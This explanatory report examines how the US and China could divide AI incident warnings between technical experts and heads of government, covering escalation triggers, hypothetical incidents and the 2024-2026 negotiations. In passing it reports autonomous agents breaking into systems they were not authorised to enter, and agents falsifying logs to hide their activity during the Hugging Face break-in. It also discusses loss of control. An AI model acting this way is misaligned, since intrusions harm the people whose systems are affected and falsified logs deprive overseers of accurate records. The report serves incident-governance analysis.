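# International AI Risk Dialogue: How to Divide Work Between Experts and Heads of Government

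## What is an AI risk dialogue, and what does it mean to escalate?

An AI risk dialogue is a recurring series of talks between governments about dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) systems: models that could help someone make a biological weapon, say, or software agents that break into networks nobody told them to enter. Governments hold such talks whether or not anything has gone wrong. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue and, alongside it, an incident channel, meaning an agreed route by which one government warns another that a particular AI incident has happened or is under way. (Washington has since September used "super intelligence", or SI, for what Beijing and most other capitals call AI.)

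In an AI risk dialogue, specialists can interpret a model evaluation or a server log but cannot commit a state to anything. Presidents and prime ministers have that authority, but they have little time, and few of them could tell an alarming log entry from a trivial one. States can let specialists handle most matters and pass the gravest ones up to leaders, or they can leave everything to one group and accept that group's limitations. The choice is harder than it looks, partly because "dialogue", "hotline" and "escalation" can each mean several things.

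### Four functions

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) uses "safety dialogues" for any event that brings together stakeholders from a range of countries to discuss AI safety. The term works for conferences, but it is too broad for a government deciding whom to put on the phone, because that government has at least four separate roles to fill.

Regular dialogue consists of scheduled talks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body with a coordinating group and specialist subgroups. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. Outside emergencies, the body would agree on definitions, share information on risks and domestic rules, write procedures for incident notification, and review past incidents.

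A notification is a factual message from one government to another about an incident. It doesn't admit fault or make a demand. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, prefer the word to "reporting" because reporting sounds like something a regulator requires. Workshop slides from NIST, the US standards agency, titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a one-way flow, typically from a company to a designated authority, within a set time after the event. No such authority exists between two governments, so each chooses whether to notify the other.

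What counts as an incident is a matter for negotiation. Karson and Koh define one as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance degrades over months.

A notification conveys what happened, whereas leaders who call each other in a crisis discuss intent, including whether the caller's government was responsible, whether it will stop, and what it will do if the other side retaliates. The September agreement kept the two separate. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

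Finally, joint response means taking action. The NIST slides define incident response as containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it, in real time, with information flowing in several directions. They also warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. The same holds between states, since even a perfectly delivered warning doesn't patch software. Karson and Koh deliberately limit their channel to communication. It would not bind either side to act, which makes it easier to agree on but leaves each government to contain incidents alone.

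The four functions depend on each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an incident line gets its first real use. But a government can have any one of the functions without the others, and people who propose "a hotline" often don't say which one they want.

### Tracks and ranks

Diplomats sort talks by how official they are. Track 1 talks are between governments, through what the U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* calls formal, traditional channels (written documents, meetings, and summits). In track 1.5 talks, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) report *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, officials meet with outside experts but take part in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 talks have no government participants. USIP sees the unofficial tracks as attractive because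 an official can float an idea without it becoming policy, and an academic can explain a government's position without having to defend it.

Both kinds have been used for hard security subjects. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a track 1.5 dialogue between the US and China on nuclear strategy, which brought together think-tank experts, retired officials and serving officers from 2004 to 2019. The best-known example on AI is a track 2 series that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the series with helping to prepare the official Geneva meeting. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the series has survived because of mutual interest, without much mutual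 trust.

Unofficial tracks can prepare definitions and keep people in touch when official contact has lapsed. But they cannot deliver an incident warning with any authority, because a professor who passes one on does not speak for a government. The incident channel therefore has to be official (track 1), and the question is then how senior the officials using it should be.

Four ranks matter in an AI risk dialogue. Technical staff test models and trace intrusions. Senior officials, such as the head of an agency or a department's director for arms control, can commit their own organisation. Ministers can commit a whole department and argue with other ministers. The head of government ranks above them all. Here the term means whoever has the last word, so it covers both the American and the Chinese president, although China's constitution gives the formal post to the premier.

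Even in routine talks, governments can send people of the wrong rank. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting under a White House special assistant and a State Department official, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. They blame the mismatch, which is plausible, but the two delegations may also have come with different aims, in which case better-matched ranks would have helped less. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each side pair senior officials with specialists.

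### Two meanings of escalation

Staff in a company's security team or a hospital ward escalate a matter by passing it to someone more senior. Scholars of war use the word for a dispute that grows more violent. Both senses appear in writing about AI incidents, sometimes on the same page. From here on, "escalation" alone means passing a matter to a more senior level of government, and "conflict escalation" means a worsening dispute between states.

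Strategists often picture conflict escalation as a ladder on which each rung is a new threshold. HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, adds sideways steps, into new places or new domains such as cyberspace, and observes that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study prepared for the US Air Force, distinguishes three ways up the ladder:

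- Deliberate: one side raises the intensity of a conflict to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal.
- Inadvertent: one side does something on purpose that it considers unremarkable, and the other side sees a threshold crossed.
- Accidental: operators make a mistake, for instance by bombing the wrong target, or leaders have failed to set proper rules for them.

Deterrence works on deliberate conflict escalation, and discipline and training reduce accidents. For inadvertent escalation, the study recommends making thresholds clear on all sides.

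An AI incident could involve two of these mechanisms, one after the other. Suppose an autonomous agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) accidentally strays from a company in one country into a power grid in another. The second country, sure that it is under attack, disables some of the first country's servers and considers this a measured reply. The first country doesn't know about the agent and sees an unprovoked strike. Escalation inside both governments is supposed to stop this sequence before the second country replies, by getting the matter to people who can hold back the reply or explain the accident.

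A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often show restraint when the stakes are high. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American policymakers chose not to retaliate after Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane. This is a fair reason to doubt the more dramatic scenarios. It also supports escalating issues to leaders, because the restraint came from people near the top, who had to hear about the aircraft before they could decide not to retaliate.

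Escalation can itself make an incident harder to resolve. The other side will take a call from a president as a sign that the matter is grave, and a leader who has taken a position finds it harder to back down than an engineer who has sent a log file. Karson and Koh want notifications to reach technical counterparts without first going up through political leaders, which would also keep small incidents from growing.

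### Tiered and single-layer arrangements

In a tiered arrangement, experts or officials handle most matters and refer the rest to ministers or heads of government according to stated criteria. The arrangement needs triggers, which are written conditions that require or permit someone to notify others of a matter or escalate it. It also needs triage, a first assessment of each report to determine how serious the matter is and who must see it. An organisation chart with several levels is not enough, because without written triggers the people at the lowest level will improvise when deciding what to escalate.

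A single-layer arrangement handles every matter at the same level. There are three versions.

MacCarthy and Schonander come close to proposing an experts-only dialogue. They call for lasting ties between technical specialists in the key agencies of both countries. The specialists would compare tests and safeguards but not negotiate, although the two governments might also promise to contact each other outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens.

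Every message goes through *one authorised office*, a staffed post with standing permission to speak to its counterpart. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Washington and Moscow agreed to create such centres in 1987, and *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that the current American and Russian ones operate around the clock.

In a *leaders-only* dialogue, heads of government, or aides who speak directly for them, handle every issue that comes in. The purest example is a leaders' hotline with no lower-level channels.

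### Four standards

An arrangement can fail in at least four ways, and each gives a standard for comparing designs.

Correct selection means escalating the right incidents. It fails when a serious incident stays with technical staff, or when trivial ones overwhelm the minister. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart of eight criteria that sorts incidents into "escalate" (international coordination required), "alert" (share information or offer support) and "discard". Of the ten incidents tested, five were classed as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The flowchart discards a case when AI played no causal part, when the case lies outside its scope, or when no later criterion applies. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the ricin plot should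 be discarded, and ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The exercise does show that written criteria can produce surprising results, and that governments can find this out in advance.

Speed is measured from when somebody first knows of a problem to when the warning reaches a person who can act on it. Delivery to an inbox does not count as reaching that person.

The third standard, ability to act, covers that person's understanding and authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". Experts without a mandate have the reverse problem, because they have the understanding but lack the authority.

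Legitimacy is whether others accept the decision. These include rival agencies at home, the companies that must carry out an order, and countries outside the dialogue whose citizens use the same models. An agreement between two technical offices to keep a dangerous finding secret might be fast and well informed but still lack legitimacy.

The standards conflict. Careful triage improves selection but takes time. Sending everything straight to leaders saves that time but gives them unchecked reports.

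### Three test cases

Three hypothetical incidents illustrate the trade-offs. Each involves country A, where the incident starts or is discovered, and country B.

**The test finding.** A laboratory in country A learns that a widely used model gives dangerous help with biology. People in country B use the model too, but nobody has been harmed yet. This looks like work for technical staff, because B mainly needs to know how to reproduce the result and block it, and a president can add little to either task. It may not be an incident under Karson and Koh's definition, because nothing has happened except a discovery. Gomez and colleagues would still put help with biological weapons on a short list that triggers their "escalate" outcome before any confirmed harm. By "escalate" they mean that countries must coordinate, which experts may be able to do by themselves. The case gets harder if anyone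 can download the model, because its developer can no longer withdraw it, and any restriction on its use would need at least a minister.

**The hospital breach.** An autonomous agent from A disables a hospital network in B, and B cannot tell whether it was an accident or an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that the United States and China would probably focus on incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Technical staff have to trace the agent, but they cannot settle whether the breach was deliberate, because an engineer in A who can explain the logs cannot vouch for what A's intelligence services have been doing. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either Washington or Beijing would assure the other in such a case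 that no deliberate attack was under way. The breach therefore seems to need senior officials or ministers, with specialists beside them, who can order a company to shut the agent down and give an assurance on behalf of the state. Karson and Koh propose sending clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents to other mechanisms, which would be difficult here because B does not know in the first hours whether the breach is such an incident.

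**The command-network intrusion.** An AI-driven intrusion reaches B's nuclear command system. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reported for Reuters that this kind of interference could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication about such an incident should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Few would dispute this, since in most nuclear states only the leader can decide whether to launch a nuclear response. But if B's president calls A's president without warning, A's president can say whether the intrusion came from A's own forces, a company's runaway agent or a third country only if someone several ranks down has already found out.

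## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed that each should be able to warn the other about an AI incident, but they have published almost nothing about how they would do so. The agreement consists of a few sentences in two government statements from September 2026. Officials and presidents had discussed AI on and off for more than two years before that, but had put little in writing.

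### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials held the first round of talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following up an understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi had reached in San Francisco. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning commission. Beijing thus involved its technology agencies but put diplomats in charge of them, which complicates MacCarthy and Schonander's complaint that it sent diplomats to meet American technicians.

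Each government published its own account of the talks. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. Geopolitechs fairly counts the meeting itself as a meaningful step given how tense relations were, but it produced no joint statement or common project. After Donald Trump returned to office, Washington showed little interest in reviving the talks, and the two governments argued mostly about chips.

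Presidents Biden and Xi took the next step in November 2024, when they met for the last time, at the Lima summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need "to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed, in formal political language, that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

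The Lima sentence states a principle and doesn't oblige either side to tell the other anything. It would also do little about the command-network intrusion. If an AI system feeds false warnings to a president who then orders a launch, a human has still made the decision, as the sentence requires.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described the result differently. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted at the time that the White House had not formally announced one. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that these were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol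 on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, later wrote that the leaders had discussed an official dialogue in May without formalising it. Washington may have regarded the talks as a discussion rather than the agreement Beijing announced.

The two governments did set a time for their next attempt. The White House announced in its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn.

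In July a swarm of some 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents made warnings between governments look more urgent. But a dispute strained relations on 8 September, when three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

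### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, days before Xi's visit, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, a senior American trade official, also took part. All three were high-ranking officials who worked on economic matters. The official Chinese account, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

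Bessent told reporters afterwards that the US-China AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok reported that he did not explain how the system would work.

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump on the 24th that the two sides could "continue" their AI dialogue, work together against misuse and keep the technology under human control, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On the 25th, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House posted a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel, and China's foreign ministry published its own list of outcomes the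 next day. Strictly speaking, Kelly and colleagues' description still holds, because the two governments have made public only parallel statements.

### Two texts and two names

The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today, an Oklahoma news site, reprinted its contents as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the Chinese list in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI passages from the two texts appear side by side below.

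| Point | White House | Chinese list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
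| Incident channel | agreed to establish one for SI incidents | agree to establish one for AI incidents |
| Terminology | the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | no such item |

The wording is so similar that negotiators probably agreed on it together, and each government then chose its own noun. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, so both governments assume that at least one has already taken place. For Bessent, that was presumably the New York meeting. Xi's word "continue" could refer back to Geneva.

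Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry responded that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to anything, and it kept writing "artificial intelligence". It thus politely declined the term without contradicting the American president.

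The disagreement is partly trivial, but it could affect what the channel covers. Trump wants the new name because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), so he seems to be renaming the whole field. But technologists already use "superintelligence" for something much narrower. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in a November essay, quoted by VOA, for a system a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Under that definition, the channel would not cover the hospital breach, which a far more ordinary agent could cause. The White House wrote that the term describes "the applicable emerging technologies" but did not say which technologies are applicable. The broad reading is much more likely, given what had happened over the summer. A one-line definition would settle the question,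 but one side would have to draft it and get the other to accept it.

The Chinese list mentions military crisis communications separately, in a paragraph after its eight numbered items, as a memorandum still to be concluded. The published wording doesn't settle whether an AI-driven intrusion into a military network would fall under military crisis communications or the AI channel.

Neither government presented the arrangement as a change of policy. At a press briefing on 28 September, a reporter suggested to Guo that the mechanism seemed closer to the limited warning arrangements between particular parties that Washington preferred than to the broad multilateral rules Beijing had long argued for. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*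 (2026). Trump said he did not want to "integrate" AI development with China and wanted to keep the American lead, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reported.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers a 10 November speech in which Bessent said he expected the next summit, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. He said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", and that they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The September texts already included that channel, but Bessent was still describing it as something to be built.

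Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where China hosted the APEC leaders on 18 and 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using SI. VOA, which reported the interview, pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents discussed, but he could not establish in a television interview whether Xi made a commitment or simply agreed with a sentiment. The September summit is a reason for caution, because the White House announced then that both leaders had agreed on a term, and Beijing answered only that it respected the American wording.

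The reported understanding is also looser than the one from Lima. It covers military decisions in general, while the Lima sentence covered only nuclear weapons, but it requires only human involvement rather than human control. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a list drawn up by software is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. He added that there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Writing them is work for military and technical staff, and the presidents could have asked for it.

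It is unclear whether the dialogue round promised for November took place. In September, ABC News described it as an AI-specific dialogue, which suggests a separate meeting. The Korea Times, however, took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's remark that the summit would advance the dialogue fits that reading. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. VOA's later article on Shenzhen mentions no separate session. If the summit was the promised exchange, the two governments kept their promise, but their specialists may not have met.

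The presidents have another opportunity in December, when the United States hosts the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Both have said they intend to go, and Reuters reported before Shenzhen that Trump and Xi were likely to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20.

### What remains undefined

The published statements leave open most of what an official would need to know on the day of an incident.

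- *Triggers.* Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security. The texts issued five days later mention only "incidents", and in November he spoke of "serious" ones. The hospital breach would probably meet the last description and might not meet the first.
- *Content.* Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give. A warning might name the model and the company, or it might state only that something had gone wrong.
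- *Staffing and rank.* Neither government has publicly named an office or a person to send and receive warnings. The contact could be a duty officer or a cabinet minister.
- *Deadlines.* Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly. Nobody has published a number of hours, or said whether the clock starts when a company notices a problem or when its government does.
- *Duties of the receiver.* EconoTimes observed that public statements do not cover what happens after an alert. The receiving government might have to acknowledge the message, investigate, or hold back a response while it waits for more facts, or it might have no duty at all.
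- *Companies.* Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing. This is a large gap, since a company will often be the first to know that its agent has strayed.
- *Confidentiality.* Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning may reveal a weakness that the receiver could exploit.

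The governments may have settled some of this in private. They would have good reason to keep contact details secret, and perhaps encryption, but less reason to keep the triggers secret, because companies need to know which incidents to report to their government. Analysts have published several proposals for filling the gaps, and nearly all of them are compatible with the September texts.

### Why the leaders went first

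Washington and Beijing began with their leaders' approval, and both had reasons to. An engineer would probably have had experts agree on definitions first, then had officials test a contact line, and then asked leaders to approve the result.

Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called head-of-state diplomacy the anchor of US-China relations, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in the Los Angeles Times' China Watch supplement rather than the newspaper's own reporting. On the US side, Bessent said the administration had begun the work "at President Trump's direction", in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

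The Geneva round had also shown that an officials' dialogue falters when presidential interest fades. By September 2026, American agencies had recently accused the Chinese government of knowing about theft from American laboratories, so few American officials would risk calling a Chinese counterpart about AI without instructions from above.

The presidents' involvement sped up the agreement. Bessent described the American proposal on a Sunday, and by the following Saturday both governments had announced a channel. Their involvement also let the two governments agree without first resolving their disputes over chips and distillation. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism doesn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. He said that in practice it would need designated contacts, a way to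 classify incidents and emergency procedures. The September texts contain none of these.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA. If he is right, waiting for experts to finish the details would have produced no agreement, and a vague channel was the best available outcome. This seems plausible for September but is less convincing as an excuse for November, because naming a contact office requires no concession on chips or any other dispute between the two countries.

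The trade talks show that negotiations started by heads of government can also produce working-level bodies. At the same May summit, the presidents chartered a Board of Trade to manage commerce in goods that raise no security concerns. By late September, according to the White House fact sheet, the Board was operating, had agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and had launched a working group on agriculture. Trade had somewhat of an advantage, because both countries already had experienced negotiators and a long list of tariffs to bargain over, whereas AI incidents are new and the agencies that understand them are young. Still, the Board went from charter to working group in about four months. The AI dialogue, counted from September, would be four months old in late January 2027.

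The order makes things harder for anyone who has to use the channel before then. Without a public contact office, criteria or procedure, a warning about the hospital breach would presumably go through an embassy, through Bessent and He, or from one president to the other. In practice, that is close to a leaders-only arrangement, although neither government has said it wants one.

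## How would a tiered arrangement work?

A tiered arrangement would replace this improvised route with a fixed one. Named technical staff would receive a report, assess it, and compare notes with their counterparts abroad. They would send it up only if it met written criteria, and whoever made the decision would then return the work to them.

### From report to follow-up

The first report could come from almost anyone, including a company that has lost track of an AI agent, a hospital whose computers have gone down, an intelligence service, or the other government. One desk should take all the reports and record when each arrived. Without that record, nobody can later prove that a warning sat unread. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists who submits and who receives reports as one of seven choices in designing any reporting system.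 Others include whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what the recipient does after receiving a report.

Staff next triage the report by judging whether it is credible and how much worse things could get if nobody acts. Their evidence will sometimes be bad. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. An officer who closes a case because a falsified log shows nothing unusual has reached the wrong conclusion despite following the procedure. Triage therefore needs a "cannot tell" category, and cases in it should go to someone more senior by default when the possible harm is large.

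The technical contacts in the two countries should usually talk before anyone decides whether to escalate, because the decision often depends on what the other side knows. For example, country B may see what looks like an attack, while country A can recognise it as a company's misbehaving agent. To talk this early, contacts need standing permission and an agreed list of what they may disclose, because the lower tier won't work in practice if a superior has to clear each message.

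The message can be short. Al-Sayed sees an advantage in the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's formatted messages because governments that want to use a form have to start thinking about technical and procedural questions they might otherwise put off. Karson and Koh suggest basing a template on existing work, such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, and the common reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A useful form would identify the system, state whether it is still running, explain how the receiver can protect itself, and name a person to call back. It should also let the sender write "unknown".

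If the case meets a trigger, staff escalate it with a brief that sets out the known facts, what is still unknown, the options, and the deadline for a decision. Each side should also tell the other that it is escalating and to what rank, because otherwise a minister from one side may call the other and reach a duty engineer.

The senior person then decides whatever the experts could not. They might order a company to shut down a system, assure the other government that nobody intended an attack, or hold back a reply. The technical staff carry out the decision, tell their counterparts what they have done, and watch for the problem to return. The post-incident review that Godek and Elmgren propose should also cover some of the cases that staff did not escalate, since a review of escalated cases alone would miss any that staff wrongly kept at their own level.

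### What each tier may decide alone

Staff also need to know what they can do without asking for approval. The United States and China have not published a division of powers, but the table gives a plausible one for technical staff, senior officials, ministers and heads of government.

| Rank | Decides alone | Sends up | Who can overrule a refusal to send up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff | Whether a report is credible; which facts to share from the agreed list; how to test a fix | Cases that meet a trigger, and serious ones that staff cannot classify | The senior official on duty, or a specialist in another agency |
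| Senior officials | Formal warnings to the other government; requests to companies; extra meetings with counterparts | Anything that needs a legal order or an assurance about the state's intentions | Any minister whose department takes part |
| Ministers | Orders to companies under existing law; assurances about their own department | Disputes between departments; possible military responses; anything touching nuclear forces | The leader's own security staff |
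| Head of government | Assurances for the whole state; whether to retaliate | Nothing | Nobody |

A decision not to escalate a case is harder to correct than most, because the people at the level above may never learn of it. Any one participant should therefore be able to send a case up, and it should stay at the lower level only if everyone who has assessed it agrees.

### The European Union's three levels

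The European Union already runs a system of this kind for cyberattacks, largely under the 2022 NIS2 directive. Hospitals, power companies and other important organisations must report significant incidents to their national authorities, with an early warning due within 24 hours of noticing. Every member state has at least one computer security incident response team, and these teams exchange technical details through their own network.

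Officials from the national cyber crisis authorities meet in a separate network, EU-CyCLONe, which deals with large-scale incidents. The directive defines these as incidents that exceed one member state's capacity to respond or that significantly affect at least two. The officials compile a shared picture of the incident, assess its consequences, propose countermeasures and help politicians make decisions. Meanwhile, the response teams continue the technical work.

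Ministers get involved through the Council, where the member governments meet. The Council has a procedure called Integrated Political Crisis Response for major crises of any kind. Any member state can ask for it to be activated, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to do so. A government that thinks the officials are underestimating an incident can therefore go straight to the political level.

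Washington and Beijing could copy the middle level, whose members read the logs and explain the consequences in terms a minister can weigh. They could also use a similar trigger, based on how far an incident has spread and whether the victim can cope. An official can judge both before anyone has explained the cause.

The comparison is limited, though, because EU members share a body of law, a court and a cybersecurity agency that provides the secretariat for both networks. They also mostly face attackers from outside the Union, so their officials seldom have to ask whether another member was responsible for an attack, whereas B's officials would ask A whether it was responsible for the hospital breach.

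### Designs for Washington and Beijing

The published designs for an American-Chinese arrangement could still influence the real one, which remains largely undefined. Two of them come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and they fit together. Godek and Elmgren describe a standing body, and Karson and Koh a line for urgent messages. (Karson Elmgren worked on both.)

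Godek and Elmgren propose an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue with four functions, ranging from agreeing on definitions to reviewing past incidents. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, much as they led the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the regular high-level talks between Washington and Beijing under President Obama. Subgroups would bring in technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, on both the military and civilian sides. Existing defence channels would handle military AI problems in the physical world, such as an autonomous vessel straying too close to another country's ship. The two governments would set up the dialogue in phases.

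Most of the four functions are work for specialists. In a tiered arrangement, the coordinating group could be the middle level. It would take up issues that a subgroup cannot settle and decide whether to refer them to a minister.

Karson and Koh propose a voluntary, civilian line that would carry only factual, technical information about incidents. They rule out using it to assign blame, share intelligence or argue about AI governance. Officials would keep it working through regular non-emergency exchanges.

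They also propose a three-tier framework that governs when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. The tiers are not ranks of government. The framework draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The NIST workshop slides describe information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions that helps people learn and prevent harm. Reporting and response begin with a particular event. These distinctions would also be useful in a tiered arrangement, since an engineer who wants to compare test methods shouldn't have to use an emergency procedure.

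The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis expects a "layered and flexible architecture" to emerge over at least one to two years. It could include technical evaluation channels between expert bodies, political oversight by national-security and diplomatic institutions, and narrow confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines such measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. She classes the September dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they have no enforcement or verification.

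Asia Society argues for layers because of what it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing body for advanced models, has voluntary arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although several members do. The expert contacts in a tiered arrangement would therefore be a US agency and a network of Chinese institutes, neither of which could issue orders.

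The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has concentrated on preparing the people involved and choosing the subject. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe quiet talks in Shanghai and Beijing in which they tested frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground. They chose to discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that humans can no longer direct or stop. They argue that neither the United States nor China can manage such risks alone, so cooperating is a strategic choice rather than a concession. The institute also works on some of the gravest matters a leader could face. Besides the incident line discussed by Kelly and colleagues, it has projects on AI in nuclear command and on CATALINK, a resilient global communications system intended to prevent conflict.

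### Where the designs disagree

Proposals differ most visibly over who should host the lower tier. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with CAISI supplying technical knowledge. The department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a serving military officer as deputy. An AI centre could pair a diplomat with a deputy from CAISI. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI, or the CAC could lead. Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that dedicated technical staff could sit in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

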